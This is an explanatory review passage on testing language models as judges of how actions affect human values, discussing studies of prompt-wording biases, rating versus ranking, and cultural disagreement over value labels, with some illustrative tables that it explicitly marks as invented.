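The participants also marked which values each action involved, which is much closer to the data needed to test the judge. Luo and colleagues used these answers to screen the questionnaires and kept data from only 10 people, according to an earlier version of the paper. The later version describes 40 participants, doesn't mention the screening, and gives the same scores for ValuePilot, so it is unclear how many people's data produced the result. If the researchers dropped participants whose answers looked inconsistent,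 the rest may be easier to predict than ordinary users. It would be more useful to compare the participants' markings with the values that GPT-4 or the network assigns to those actions.

### Pictures of homes

A judge inside a robot would have to work from camera images. In *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) tested five models, all available in May 2024, on 12 generated pictures of homes, such as a child crying alone in a bedroom and a pot boiling over. Fourteen volunteers, all researchers or professors, named the relevant element in each picture, if there was one, and the most common answer became the reference. Each model answered the prompt "Identify what is the element that needs attention in this image" three times for each picture.

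The best model, LLaVA 34B, matched the reference 42% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o and 14% for the weakest model. The differences between the models were not statistically significant.

Abbo and Belpaeme deliberately asked people and models a vague question about what needs attention, rather than about a particular value, because they thought theories such as Schwartz's are hard to apply to simple household scenes. This differs from asking what promotes safety, since a smoke alarm on the ceiling promotes safety without needing attention. A single picture also can't show whether anything got better or worse, because there is no earlier state to compare it with.

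The reference answers explain some of the low scores. For a picture of a dog that has been sick on the carpet, five of the 14 volunteers gave the answer used as the reference, so a volunteer picked at random would match it only 36% of the time. For a picture of a family sitting apart and looking at their phones, the most common answer was that the image was deformed, which describes a flaw in the generated image rather than the scene.

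Some of the mismatches also look like good answers. In 14% of them, a model reported nothing relevant in one of the two pictures meant to contain nothing relevant, while most volunteers named an object. In another 16%, the model's answer showed more awareness of the situation than the volunteers' answers did, for instance by expressing concern for a woman who had slipped when most volunteers just pointed to her. Counting all of these as correct would raise the average score across the five models from about 0.32 to about 0.52. The remaining errors are more worrying, such as one model's response to a picture of a man crying in the shower, which pointed out the importance of keeping the bathroom clean.

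In an earlier study, *Social Value Alignment in Large Language Models* by Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues, people judged the models' responses instead of the reverse. Five models and three people responded to 20 situations at home, and 222 other people rated the responses. They rated those from GPT-3, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 about as highly as those from people. Raters' agreement with GPT-4's responses averaged 8.19 on a scale from 1 to 10.

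By 2023, the better models could propose actions that people found acceptable at home. Abbo and colleagues used people's agreement with the actions as an indirect measure of value alignment, so that they didn't have to explain the concept or choose values for each situation. But overall approval can't replace a score for one value, because a rater may agree with a tactful lie that is kind even though it demotes honesty.

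### Testing words against effects

None of these results shows how well skill at recognising an expressed value carries over to judging what an action does. It wouldn't help to compare GPT-3's 0.61 on game outcomes with the 0.48 correlation between model and human ratings of value expression in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, because the two figures measure different things on very different material.

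A direct test would give one judge matched descriptions that vary what a person says about a value separately from how their action affects it. Suppose a manager changes how a company divides its bonuses. In half of the descriptions the gap between the highest and lowest bonus narrows, and in the other half it widens. In each half, the manager sometimes praises equality and sometimes dismisses it. The judge scores only the effect on equality, from −2 to +2. The averages below are invented.

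| | Manager praises equality | Manager dismisses equality |
|---|---|---|
| Gap narrows | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Gap widens | −0.2 | −1.4 |

Changing the effect moves this judge's score by 1.8 points, and changing only the spoken words moves it by 1.2. The judge responds mostly to the effect, but the words still influence it heavily when they should make no difference.

Ordinary test items could easily fail to reveal this problem. If most managers who praise equality also narrow the gap, most items will fall in the top left or bottom right of the table, where the judge gets the direction right.

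The same experiment could test how well the judge predicts a rule's effects. Half of the descriptions would state the new bonuses, and the other half would give only the rule and the staff's current pay. If the judge is accurate with the first kind and poor with the second, it can assess equality but can't work out what the rule will do. The designer could then run a simulation and give the judge the results. If the judge is poor with both kinds, better predictions won't help much.

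### Dividing €120

Even a judge with perfect foresight can't say which outcome is fairer until someone defines fairness. Suppose Mira and Tom earn €120 for clearing a garden. Mira worked nine hours and Tom three. Tom needs €80 to repair his wheelchair, and Mira needs €40 for groceries. They could split the money evenly, or Mira could take €80 and Tom €40. Which division is fairer depends on whether fairness means rewarding work or meeting needs.

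We can answer by choosing a meaning of fairness, working out the ideal division under it, and measuring how far Mira's share is from that ideal.

| Meaning of fairness | Ideal division (Mira / Tom) | Distance of €60 / €60 | Distance of €80 / €40 | Fairer division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality: the same for each | €60 / €60 | €0 | €20 | €60 / €60 |
| Need: what each person requires | €40 / €80 | €20 | €40 | €60 / €60 |
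| Desert: pay in proportion to hours | €90 / €30 | €30 | €10 | €80 / €40 |

We can score the change from the even division to the uneven one as a transition, using the fall in distance divided by €120. The score is about −0.17 if fairness means equality, −0.17 if it means need and +0.17 if it means desert. The facts are the same each time and the judge has nothing left to predict, but the transition demotes fairness under the first two definitions and promotes it under the third.

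A model asked only "which is fairer?" will usually still answer. If it chooses an even division, it could be applying equality or need, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. A designer might conclude that the judge bases fairness on need, then find that it scores every payment to a disabled person as unfair because the payment is unequal.

The missing definition also affects measured agreement. Suppose ten people label this case, and four have equality in mind, three need and three desert. The equality and need groups choose the even division, and the desert group chooses the other. Two people picked at random would agree only 53% of the time, even though all ten applied their own definitions correctly. A judge that goes by desert would match only three of the ten, so it would look inaccurate even if it also applied its definition correctly.

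A longer definition doesn't necessarily help. In the ValuePilot questionnaire, Luo and colleagues describe fairness as the pursuit of "justice and equality" and add that everyone should have equal opportunities and rights. Mira could still argue that justice requires paying her for her hours, and Tom could argue that an equal opportunity to get around requires a working wheelchair.

Stating the rule that decides such cases helps the model judge them. Kwon and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. GPT-3 judged whether the second player's response fitted a user's preference, such as rejecting any offer below 30% or below 60%. It remained accurate with a single example if the example included a short explanation, but without the explanation its accuracy fell by about 32% on average. This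 makes sense because rejecting an offer of 20% fits both preferences, so the judge needs the explanation to identify which one the user has.

Sometimes the rule itself needs more detail. In the garden example, "desert" meant hours worked. If Tom cleared as much ground in three hours as Mira did in nine, paying by results would give them €60 each, so the even division would be fairer under desert as well.

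## Experiments that change the prompt, the scale or the model

Once a designer has defined fairness and described the facts, nothing else should affect a judge's score, including the order in which the prompt lists the options and which model does the judging. Researchers can check this without reference labels by keeping the item the same, changing one other thing, and counting how often the score changes.

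### Running the same prompt again

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At temperature 0 the model takes the most likely next word, while at 1 it often picks less likely ones. De la Cruz and colleagues ran their value detector with Gemma 3 once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 1, and the micro F1 stayed between 0.339 and 0.341. They attribute this stability to their restrictive prompts, which leave the model few plausible answers.

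All four runs used the same instructions, so they don't show how a reworded prompt would affect the results. The wording could still bias stable results, as a loaded question does in a survey that gives the same results when repeated.

Two runs can also have equal F1 scores but different labels. For every 100 values that the annotators marked, Gemma found about 45 and added about 118 wrong ones. A second run could find 45 others and add 118 others, and its F1 would be the same although the two runs had no label in common. The real runs were surely much more alike than that. But random changes mostly cancel out over 7,600 sentences, so we'd expect a steady F1 even if many individual labels changed. The share of sentences that get the same labels in both runs would show how consistent the labels are. *SaGE* (2024), an early study of consistency on moral questions, had already concluded that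 accuracy and consistency are independent problems.

### Action, inaction and the word "no"

The most detailed experiments on wording ask models for moral verdicts, such as whether to approve of an action. Applying their results to value judges is an inference, because a moral verdict depends on all considerations rather than a single value. The inference is reasonable where the answer format causes the result, since value judges also answer yes or no, choose between options and pick labels.

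*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models tend to favour inaction and to answer "no". *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that both tendencies appeared in models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, but that part of the study used only 13 pairs of scenarios.

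Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test with 218 pairs of scenarios. In the first scenario of one pair, a friend will put an injured deer out of its misery if you say so, while in the second, the friend will do it unless you object. The model must answer whether you should step in. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first scenario and lets it die in the second, so a model that answers "no" to both is inconsistent about whether the deer should be killed.

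| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The larger model in each family did better, but size may not be the reason, because training differs too. Gemini answered "no" to both least often, but it was less consistent than Llama 3.1 70B because it often answered "yes" to both.

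These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary scenarios, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when prompted to reason like different moral philosophers. On average, the eight models answered "no" to both 30% of the time on the selected scenarios and 17% of the time on a random sample from the full pool.

A value judge could have a similar weakness. "The council closes the shrine" and "the council lets the shrine close" may describe the same loss for tradition, but a judge that treats inaction as harmless would score the second closer to zero.

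### Separating the word from the verdict

A model may answer "no" too often because of the word itself, its place in the list of options or a bias against approving. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these causes with about 1.35 million queries to ten recent models, using a common set of 18 dilemmas for the main results. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether it opposed one. Huang also varied which answer came first and, in some prompts, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

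Suppose a model supports a course of action 30% of the time when "yes" is the supportive answer and 90% of the time when "no" is. The average of 60% estimates its view, and the difference of −0.6 measures its pull towards "no". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the difference was −0.91, close to the −1 of a model that always answers "no". A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the last option accounted for −0.21. Asking both versions of the question with the options in both orders, then averaging the answers, would cancel these two effects.

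With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna's difference was only −0.08, so it would pass an ordinary test with reversed questions. But when Huang used neutral labels, the model leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever label stood for it. A bias towards affirming and a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled out in the ordinary test. A judge with this tendency might answer "does this promote fairness?" too favourably, even if a yes/no test found no bias.

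Reasoning before answering helped some models more than others. It moved Sonnet 4.5's difference 0.70 closer to zero, but in Sonnet 4.6 the pull towards a word remained even at maximum reasoning. Even when asked to reason, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99% of queries at the low-effort setting.

The bias mattered most when a model was close to undecided. A model that clearly favoured one course of action usually gave the same verdict under every wording, so almost any judge will look consistent on a test made up of easy items.

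### Labels, order and punctuation

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) made smaller changes. They used scenarios from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail, and asked the model to choose who survives. They wrote 16 versions of the prompt that differed in details such as the separators between sections, the order of the two cases, and whether the labels were "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)".

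Llama 3.1 70B made the same choice under all 16 versions of the prompt in 12.6% of scenarios. The figure was 1.3% for Llama 3 8B and practically zero for two other small models. All four models are old by now. They were run at a temperature of 0.6, so a few of the changes would probably have happened even with an identical prompt.

Mistral 7B changed its choice in 78% of scenarios when the two cases swapped places, but in only 10% when they stayed in place and swapped labels. Oh and Demberg read this as a preference for a label, although a preference for a position seems to fit the figures better.

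Such a preference can look like a moral view. They re-examined data from an earlier study in which Case 1 was about three times as likely as Case 2 to be the option that favoured the larger group, and also about three times as likely to be the one that favoured pets over people. A model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favour saving more lives and saving pets instead of people. The same could happen with a judge that compares the states before and after an action. If the later state always comes second and the judge leans towards the second option, norms will tend to look like improvements.

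In Oh and Demberg's scenarios where the groups differed in only one respect, Llama 3.1 70B's choices varied with the prompt in about 16% of cases when it chose between people and pets, and in 70% when it chose between men and women. That fits Huang's finding about undecided models. It also makes the 70% figure less worrying, because a model that rightly has no preference between men and women still has to pick one. Value judges should be allowed to answer "no difference" so that tests don't count indifference as inconsistency.

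Results also vary widely between experiments. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) kept the scenarios fixed and varied only the framing, and contradiction rates ranged from near zero to 78%.

### Rating and ranking

*VALUEFLOW* tested value scoring itself, but only on texts. For each of Schwartz's values, several models scored 10,000 texts, either by rating each one from −10 to 10 or by ranking them. The researchers also paraphrased the prompts and compared the scores with human labels.

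| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Gap between the highest and lowest model | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Texts whose sign differed between models | 48% | 29% |
| Change in score after a paraphrase | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Sign matches human labels | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Order of two texts matches human labels | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking was steadier than direct rating on every measure. Scores that bunch near zero would also vary less, but ranking matched human labels better too, which suggests that bunching isn't the whole explanation. Some of the gain may come from averaging, since a ranking score combines several comparisons while a direct rating is one answer. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of queries.

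Ranking reduced the variation between models more than the variation between paraphrases. The standard deviation between models fell by about 60%, while the average change after a paraphrase fell by 36%. Even with ranking, models disagreed in 29% of cases about whether a text supported or opposed the value.

In a separate check with 25 people, the ranking scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings from four models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points.

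Huang's results are more favorable to ratings. Models rated how acceptable each of the two courses was on scales of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, with varied wording and the ends of the scale sometimes reversed. Huang subtracted one course's rating from the other's to get a score between −1 and 1. The typical spread between versions was about 0.14, compared with shifts of up to 0.9 for yes-or-no questions.

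The two findings are compatible. Huang compared versions of a question within each model, and subtracting one rating from another removes any general tendency that model has to rate high or low. The biggest problem in *VALUEFLOW* was that different models used the scale differently. A designer who keeps one judge could therefore do well by rating the states before and after an action, while one who expects to replace or combine judges has more to gain from ranking.

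Existing comparisons provide less evidence about the effect of adding definitions to the names of values. Value Lens used full specifications, while the Russian study by Chetvergov and colleagues used only names, but their texts and tasks also differed. To isolate the effect, a tester would run the same model on the same texts with and without definitions.

### Replacing the model

In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), seven models assigned blame in more than 10,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models were moderately self-consistent but agreed little with one another.

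Two models could be equally repeatable and still assign the blame differently, so a designer who tests only one judge may mistake its consistency for evidence that its answers reflect the case. The models' disagreement also had a benefit, since their combined verdicts on blame came close to the human consensus.

Part of the disagreement could come from missing facts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses posts from the same kind of forum, and its prompt includes a verdict for posts that don't contain enough information. A value judge could have the same option, separate from "not at stake", so it doesn't have to guess.

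### What the remedies leave untouched

Keeping the definitions, prompt and settings the same makes scores easier to repeat and lets others inspect the set-up. It also preserves any bias in the wording, so if the prompt raises fairness scores, it will raise them every time. The judge can still change when the prompt doesn't, because providers can change a model without changing its name. Huang's supplement documents a case where behaviour changed in this way. Designers can avoid this by running a saved copy of an open model, as de la Cruz and colleagues did.

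**Averaging over paraphrases** reduces the effect of accidental features of one prompt, but not errors that all the paraphrases share. Four versions of "does this promote fairness?" all invite a yes, and none of them can supply a fact that the description omits. The average can also mislead. If half the versions give +1 and half give −1, the average is 0, the same score as for an action with no effect. The designer should keep the individual scores and flag cases where they disagree in this way.

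**Asking for reasons first.** Lee and colleagues tried four prompts against the preference for inaction. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before answering, made "no" to both less common on average, though it also turned some answers into "yes" to both. Asking it to argue against its own first answer, or to imagine the opposite version of the scenario, made "no" to both more common. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that commits to inaction early then rationalises it. The sample prompt for the mutual-aid community asks for a score and then a reason, so reversing that order would be easy to try.

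**Using free text.** Huang also had models describe their decision in their own words instead of choosing from options, and had a second model classify the answer. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers. This method removes the effect of particular answer words and positions, but it does not correct a bad judgement. Value scores would probably be harder to classify, because identifying which of two actions a model chose is simpler than deciding whether "somewhat fairer" means +1 or +2.

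**Combining models.** A panel reduces errors that differ from model to model. Suppose each model's errors have a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The average of n models then has an error of:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the errors are independent, averaging five models reduces the error to 45% of σ. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models only reduces it to 77%, and no number of models can bring it below 71%. The formula describes errors that vary around zero, so averaging does not reduce a bias that all the models share. Most of the models in the Russian study would probably confuse universalism with benevolence again, and averaging their answers would probably not remove the error.

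### A test with ten items

Before using a judge to compare norms, a designer can test it on ten transitions from their own system. Several should be close calls, because wording affects those judgments most, and at least one should leave the value unaffected. Two items can describe the same change, once as something an authority does and once as something it lets happen.

The designer then writes four versions of the instructions, with the same definition and facts but different wording, and asks someone else to confirm that they mean the same thing. Each version has two forms, one listing the scores from −2 to +2 and the other from +2 to −2. That gives eight prompts per item and 80 queries in total. Running one of the prompts eight times on every item takes another 80 queries and shows how much of the variation is chance. All 160 queries should use the temperature the judge will have in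 practice, and the designer should repeat them with a second model.

| Statistic | Calculation | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exact stability | Share of items with the same score under all eight prompts | Scores depend on the prompt |
| Sign flips | Share of items that get both a positive and a negative score | Direction is unreliable |
| Spread from wording and order | Standard deviation of each item's eight scores, averaged over items | Effect of the prompt, if larger than the spread from chance |
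| Spread from chance | The same figure for the eight identical runs | One answer per item isn't enough |
| Order effect | Average score with −2 listed first, minus the average with +2 listed first | Pull towards the first or last option |
| Agreement between models | Share of items where both models' average scores have the same direction | Results depend on the choice of model |

"Not at stake" can count as 0 in the averages, but the designer should also report how often it appears under some prompts and not others.

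If the judge compares two states instead of scoring a transition, the designer should swap the states too. Suppose the judge scores how much fairer the second state is than the first, and gives +2 in the original order and 0 after the swap. A judge with no position bias that gave +2 first would give −2 after the swap. Half the difference between the two scores, +1, estimates the real change, and half their sum, also +1, estimates the bias towards whichever state comes second.

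The report should include the prompts and enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* recommends recording the exact model version, its settings, the list of values and how the value detector reads its input. Huang's results are a reason to also record the date and how much reasoning the model actually did.

Ten items can reveal a very unstable judge, but they are too few to confirm that a judge is stable. If none of the ten changes sign, the true rate of sign flips on similar items could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. A designer who sees no flips should repeat the test with more items before relying on the judge.

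## Comparisons across languages, cultures and individual raters

Suppose a doctor discusses treatment with a patient and her adult children, and the family chooses a treatment. A judge has to score the effect on autonomy. In one community, autonomy means that the patient decides for herself, so the meeting slightly demotes autonomy (−1). In another, it means that she decides with the people close to her, so the meeting promotes autonomy. A judge could give a score of −1 under every wording of the prompt and still be wrong for everyone in the second community.

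Cultural bias in a judge has three possible sources. The judge may apply one community's meaning of autonomy to everybody. It may detect some values more readily than others, for instance by always scoring autonomy in medical scenes but overlooking children's duty to their mother. Or the reference labels may all come from one community, which makes a judge that uses that community's meaning look more accurate than one that uses another. If developers also train the judge on those labels, it learns that community's meaning.

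Each of these would show up in different evidence. To test for a biased meaning, researchers could have people from communities A and B label the same scenes, then run the judge on those scenes with no definition of autonomy, with A's definition, and with B's. The kappas below are invented.

| Definition in the prompt | Agreement with raters from A | Agreement with raters from B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.35 |
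| A's | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| B's | 0.36 | 0.58 |

Giving the judge B's definition raises its agreement with B's raters from about 0.35 to 0.58, so this judge understood the scenes and had been using A's meaning by default. The top row alone wouldn't show this, because agreement could also be lower if B's raters disagreed more among themselves. If agreement had stayed near 0.35, either the judge couldn't apply the definition or the definition didn't capture what people in B mean.

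If a judge detects some values better than others, its recall will differ between values. The fairest test of this uses scenes where raters from both communities agree that a value is at stake, because its meaning is then not in dispute. A tester can check for narrow reference labels by keeping the judge's answers and swapping one community's labels for the other's. In the top row, the same answers score 0.60 with labels from A and 0.35 with labels from the other community, so a developer who only had raters from A would report 0.60.

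The ValueEval data can't support these comparisons, because each language team labelled different texts.

Lists of values from different cultures sometimes don't match. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) maps twelve Chinese social values onto Schwartz's and reports that one Chinese value often covers a whole region of his circle. Suppose one such value spans conformity, security and benevolence, and a norm promotes two of these and demotes the third. The average of the three scores would be mildly positive, but people who hold the value might see the norm as a clear violation of it. It would be safer to describe the local value in the prompt and ask the model about it directly.

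### How far Americans differ from one another

People disagree about values even within one country. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly posts from X express each of Schwartz's nineteen values, on a scale from 0 to 6. Participants had to complete a short training and pass a test on it before rating. Each rated 30 posts, and the typical post had six raters.

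Epstein and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two raters rank the nineteen values for a post. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Compared with an individual rater | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt only | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
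| GPT-4o fine-tuned on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| The fine-tuned model adapted to that rater | 0.334 |

All of these figures are low, partly because of the measure. Most ratings are 0. If two people each mark one value but choose different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree on the other seventeen values. The calculation also leaves out pairs who rate everything 0, although they agree perfectly. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the figures.

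Disagreement also varied by value. On average, a rater's score was 1.62 points from the other raters' mean for humility and for caring, but only 0.41 points for personal security. Raters rarely saw personal security in a post, and when nearly everybody answers 0 there is little room to differ, so the low figure doesn't mean that Americans share a clear idea of personal security.

The study also tests, on a small scale, whether GPT-4o identifies each value as people do. To include enough examples of rare values, Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out posts likely to express each one. People rated its picks for nature 3.1 on average, compared with 0.5 for the other posts. For humility the averages were 1.43 and 1.35, a difference that could be chance, so GPT-4o's picks had almost no relation to what these raters called humility.

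For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether they would find it in a post. Republicans were also more likely to mark several values, including hedonism, self-direction and humility. Two American panels with a different political balance would therefore produce different reference labels for the same posts, so the problem of narrow labels arises even within one country.

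### Adapting a judge to one rater

Epstein and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4o on the average ratings of the 600 posts that people agreed about most. Then they wrote 25 calibration questions, each asking how far one post reflects one value. They used a pilot study, in which 51 people rated the same 30 posts, to choose the post-value pairs that best captured the differences between raters. For each value, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) combined a person's 25 answers with the fine-tuned model's ratings to predict that person's own rating.

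Together, the two steps raised the correlation from 0.165 to 0.334. Fine-tuning on the consensus added 0.129, and adapting to the individual added 0.040. So GPT-4o's main weakness was its poor fit to these people's shared use of the words.

Even the 0.040 improvement may overstate the benefit of the 25 answers. The random forests were trained on ratings of 3,000 posts, so some of the improvement could come from the extra data. The test also used new posts but the same people whose ratings were in the training data, so the improvement might be smaller for someone who joined later and answered the 25 questions.

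The fine-tuned model agreed with individual raters more than they agreed with each other. An average of several people's ratings also agrees with individuals better than a single person does, because individual quirks cancel out, and the model did about as well as the average of eight or more raters. Its higher agreement therefore isn't a sign that it reads posts better than people do. A judge that predicts the average well is still useful, provided the designer wants that particular group's average. Here the group was entirely American, and Epstein and colleagues leave other countries to future work.

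### Expert checks on Russian posts

In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) collected about 7.5 million public posts from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, and filtered out spam and posts with neither value-related nor political content. GPT-4 then labelled 20,000 of the remaining posts for Schwartz's ten values. It labelled each post five times, with the posts shuffled into different batches.

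The labels were checked in two ways. Three experts took one value at a time and answered yes or no for 200 posts per value. Three other experts labelled 1,000 posts and could mark several of the ten values for each post. The table gives results from the first check. Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters, and precision and recall compare the majority of GPT-4's five answers with the majority of the experts.

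| Value | Agreement among GPT-4's runs | Agreement among experts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Benevolence | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Self-direction | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Power | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Universalism | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Average of all ten | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

GPT-4's labels were far more consistent across runs than the experts' labels were with one another, but this consistency poorly predicted whether the experts would accept a label. Even when GPT-4 identified a value in all five runs, a majority of the experts confirmed it only 58% of the time on average.

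When GPT-4 could mark any number of values, it marked universalism about five times as often as the expert majority did. In the other Russian study, by Chetvergov and colleagues, language models could name only one value and chose universalism too rarely, judged against labels from two models rather than from people. A correction for one answer format could therefore make the errors worse in another. However, the experts agreed so little on universalism that three different experts might have produced quite different majorities.

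The experts who saw the whole list agreed much more, with an overall kappa of 0.60. They were different people labeling different posts, so the list may not be the reason. But it's plausible that deciding whether a post expresses conformity is easier when tradition is also an option. A designer who collects reference labels could try both formats before attributing low agreement to the raters.

Milkova and Rudnev suggest that GPT-4 disagreed with the experts mostly where the experts disagreed with each other. Conformity fits this pattern, with a kappa of 0.27 between the experts and an F1 of 0.37 for GPT-4. Hedonism doesn't fit it, because GPT-4's F1 was only 0.34 even though the experts agreed fairly well (kappa of 0.60).

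### A lean towards openness

Many of GPT-4's errors were confusions between related values. When Milkova and Rudnev merged the ten values into Schwartz's four groups, GPT-4's F1 against the second set of experts rose from 0.53 to 0.64. Where GPT-4 and the expert majority had no group in common, most of the errors were toward openness to change. GPT-4 assigned that group to about 10% of the posts that the experts had placed under conservation, and to about 10% of those under self-transcendence. It assigned conservation to posts they had placed under openness to change only 1.8% of the time.

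Three kinds of post recurred:

- People wrote that they wanted to be healthy. The experts read this as a wish for security, and GPT-4 apparently read it as fitness or self-improvement.
- People described exhaustion or a struggle to cope. The experts saw an attempt to keep some stability, while GPT-4 probably treated the struggle as a chance for growth.
- People longed for a heart-to-heart talk or wrote about loyalty. The experts labelled this as care for others, and GPT-4 seemed to focus on the personal reflection.

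The error pattern is good evidence that GPT-4's detection is uneven, but it doesn't establish that the cause is a Western reading of Russian posts. The ValueEval labels also count health under security, so on the health posts the experts were following the theory and GPT-4 was departing from it. American experts might have marked the same mistakes, which could be tested by showing them translations of the posts.

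At an earlier stage of the project, crowd-workers and GPT-3.5 each decided whether a post expressed any value. Both had an F1 of 0.65 against experts, but the crowd-workers tended to miss values in posts about politics, pride in one's children and enjoyment of life, whereas GPT-3.5 often mistakenly found values in advertisements and stock inspirational phrases.

Milkova and Rudnev also trained a smaller model on GPT-4's labels, and like GPT-4, it overestimated openness to change compared with human judgements. The smaller model reached an F1 of 0.71 on posts it hadn't seen. GPT-4 had labelled those posts too, so the score measures how well the smaller model reproduces GPT-4's labels.

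*Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026), a later paper on non-English posts, compared several models, prompts and instruction languages. The models interpreted the values differently. The researchers then repeatedly studied the errors and revised the prompt, which reduced false labels and brought the results closer to the experts'. They turned recurring errors into rules for when an expert should check a label. For example, a rule for the VKontakte data could send an expert every post that mentions health and is labeled self-direction.

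This is a sensible use of experts' time, because they see the posts the judge is most likely to get wrong. But each round of calibration moves the judge towards those experts' reading. If the experts are a poor sample of the community the judge will serve, calibration adds their bias to the judge while raising its measured accuracy.

### Summaries that changed the values

Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) give some vivid examples of cultural drift in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*. They asked a 2021 version of GPT-3 to summarise texts with clear values, rather than score them, and then read the summaries for changes.

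| Text | Summaries | Kept the original values |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 |
| Simone de Beauvoir on men's ideal of women | 9 | 3 |
| Angela Merkel on refugees | 20 | 6 |
| French government statement on secularism | 12 | 1 |
| UN convention on discrimination against women | 8 | 7 |

The firearms law makes gun ownership a privilege that depends on public safety. One of GPT-3's summaries instead contained a warning that the right to self-defence was ending and a call for readers to contact their representatives. Some summaries of Merkel's speech contained arguments for limiting immigration. Johnson and colleagues interpret these changes as a drift towards American values, and note that 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English.

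These results are weak evidence about whether GPT-3 could *recognise* the values. It was a base model, trained to continue text plausibly rather than to follow instructions. An angry political post may be a likely continuation of a gun law followed by "TL;DR", even if the model would have correctly named the value the law prioritises when asked. Current models receive much more training in following instructions, so the counts are mainly of historical interest.

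The case for a drift toward American values also has weaknesses. Johnson and colleagues mostly chose texts they expected to clash with mainstream American values, and they had no matched set of texts that agreed with those values. The one American text, a speech by Malcolm X, was also badly distorted, but it attacked the American mainstream of its time.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the UN text and a similar one from UNESCO stayed stable because people from many cultures wrote them together and because such documents use careful, neutral wording. But the texts were only loosely stable. Under the UNESCO passage, everyone involved with AI systems should reduce the harm these systems do to the environment. Three of the seven published excerpts from the summaries don't mention that harm, and one of those calls AI a powerful tool for tackling climate change.

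The study is most relevant to designers who have one model summarise a long meeting before another scores it. If the summary misrepresents a safety rule as an attack on liberty, even a perfect judge will give the wrong score.

It also shows how hard it is to keep a prompt the same across languages. GPT-3 did worse as languages got further from English, and struggled with Lithuanian, so a poor score in one language might reflect weak comprehension rather than a cultural lean. A tester could catch this by adding plain factual questions in each language, such as who chose the treatment. Translation can also force a choice that the English prompt doesn't require. The instruction to summarise "for a second grader" doesn't specify the pupil's gender in English, but in French the pupil must be masculine or feminine. In one pair of outputs, the masculine version added a negation that reversed de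 Beauvoir's meaning, though a difference in a single pair could be chance.

### A model's opinions are indirect evidence

Researchers have more often asked models for their own opinions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models' answers with the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries, and concludes that advanced models don't reflect the diversity of human values.

A language model can have skewed opinions about which values matter most and still judge accurately whether an action promotes a value. Johnson and colleagues cite survey results in which about 70% of Americans put freedom above security, compared with 51% of Australians, but people in both countries could still agree that a curfew makes people less free.

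Still, people's judgements aren't fully separate from their opinions. The priorities of Epstein's raters predicted what they saw. A survey result is therefore a good reason to test a judge on particular values. If a survey shows that a model strongly favours freedom, the designer can check whether the model overstates losses of freedom more than losses of security.

### One judge for each community

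If communities mean different things by a value, a designer can give each community its own judge, with that community's definition in the prompt. Each score then has a definite meaning, and members can check whether the judge applied their definition. The two mutual-aid groups with different rules for fairness are an easy case.

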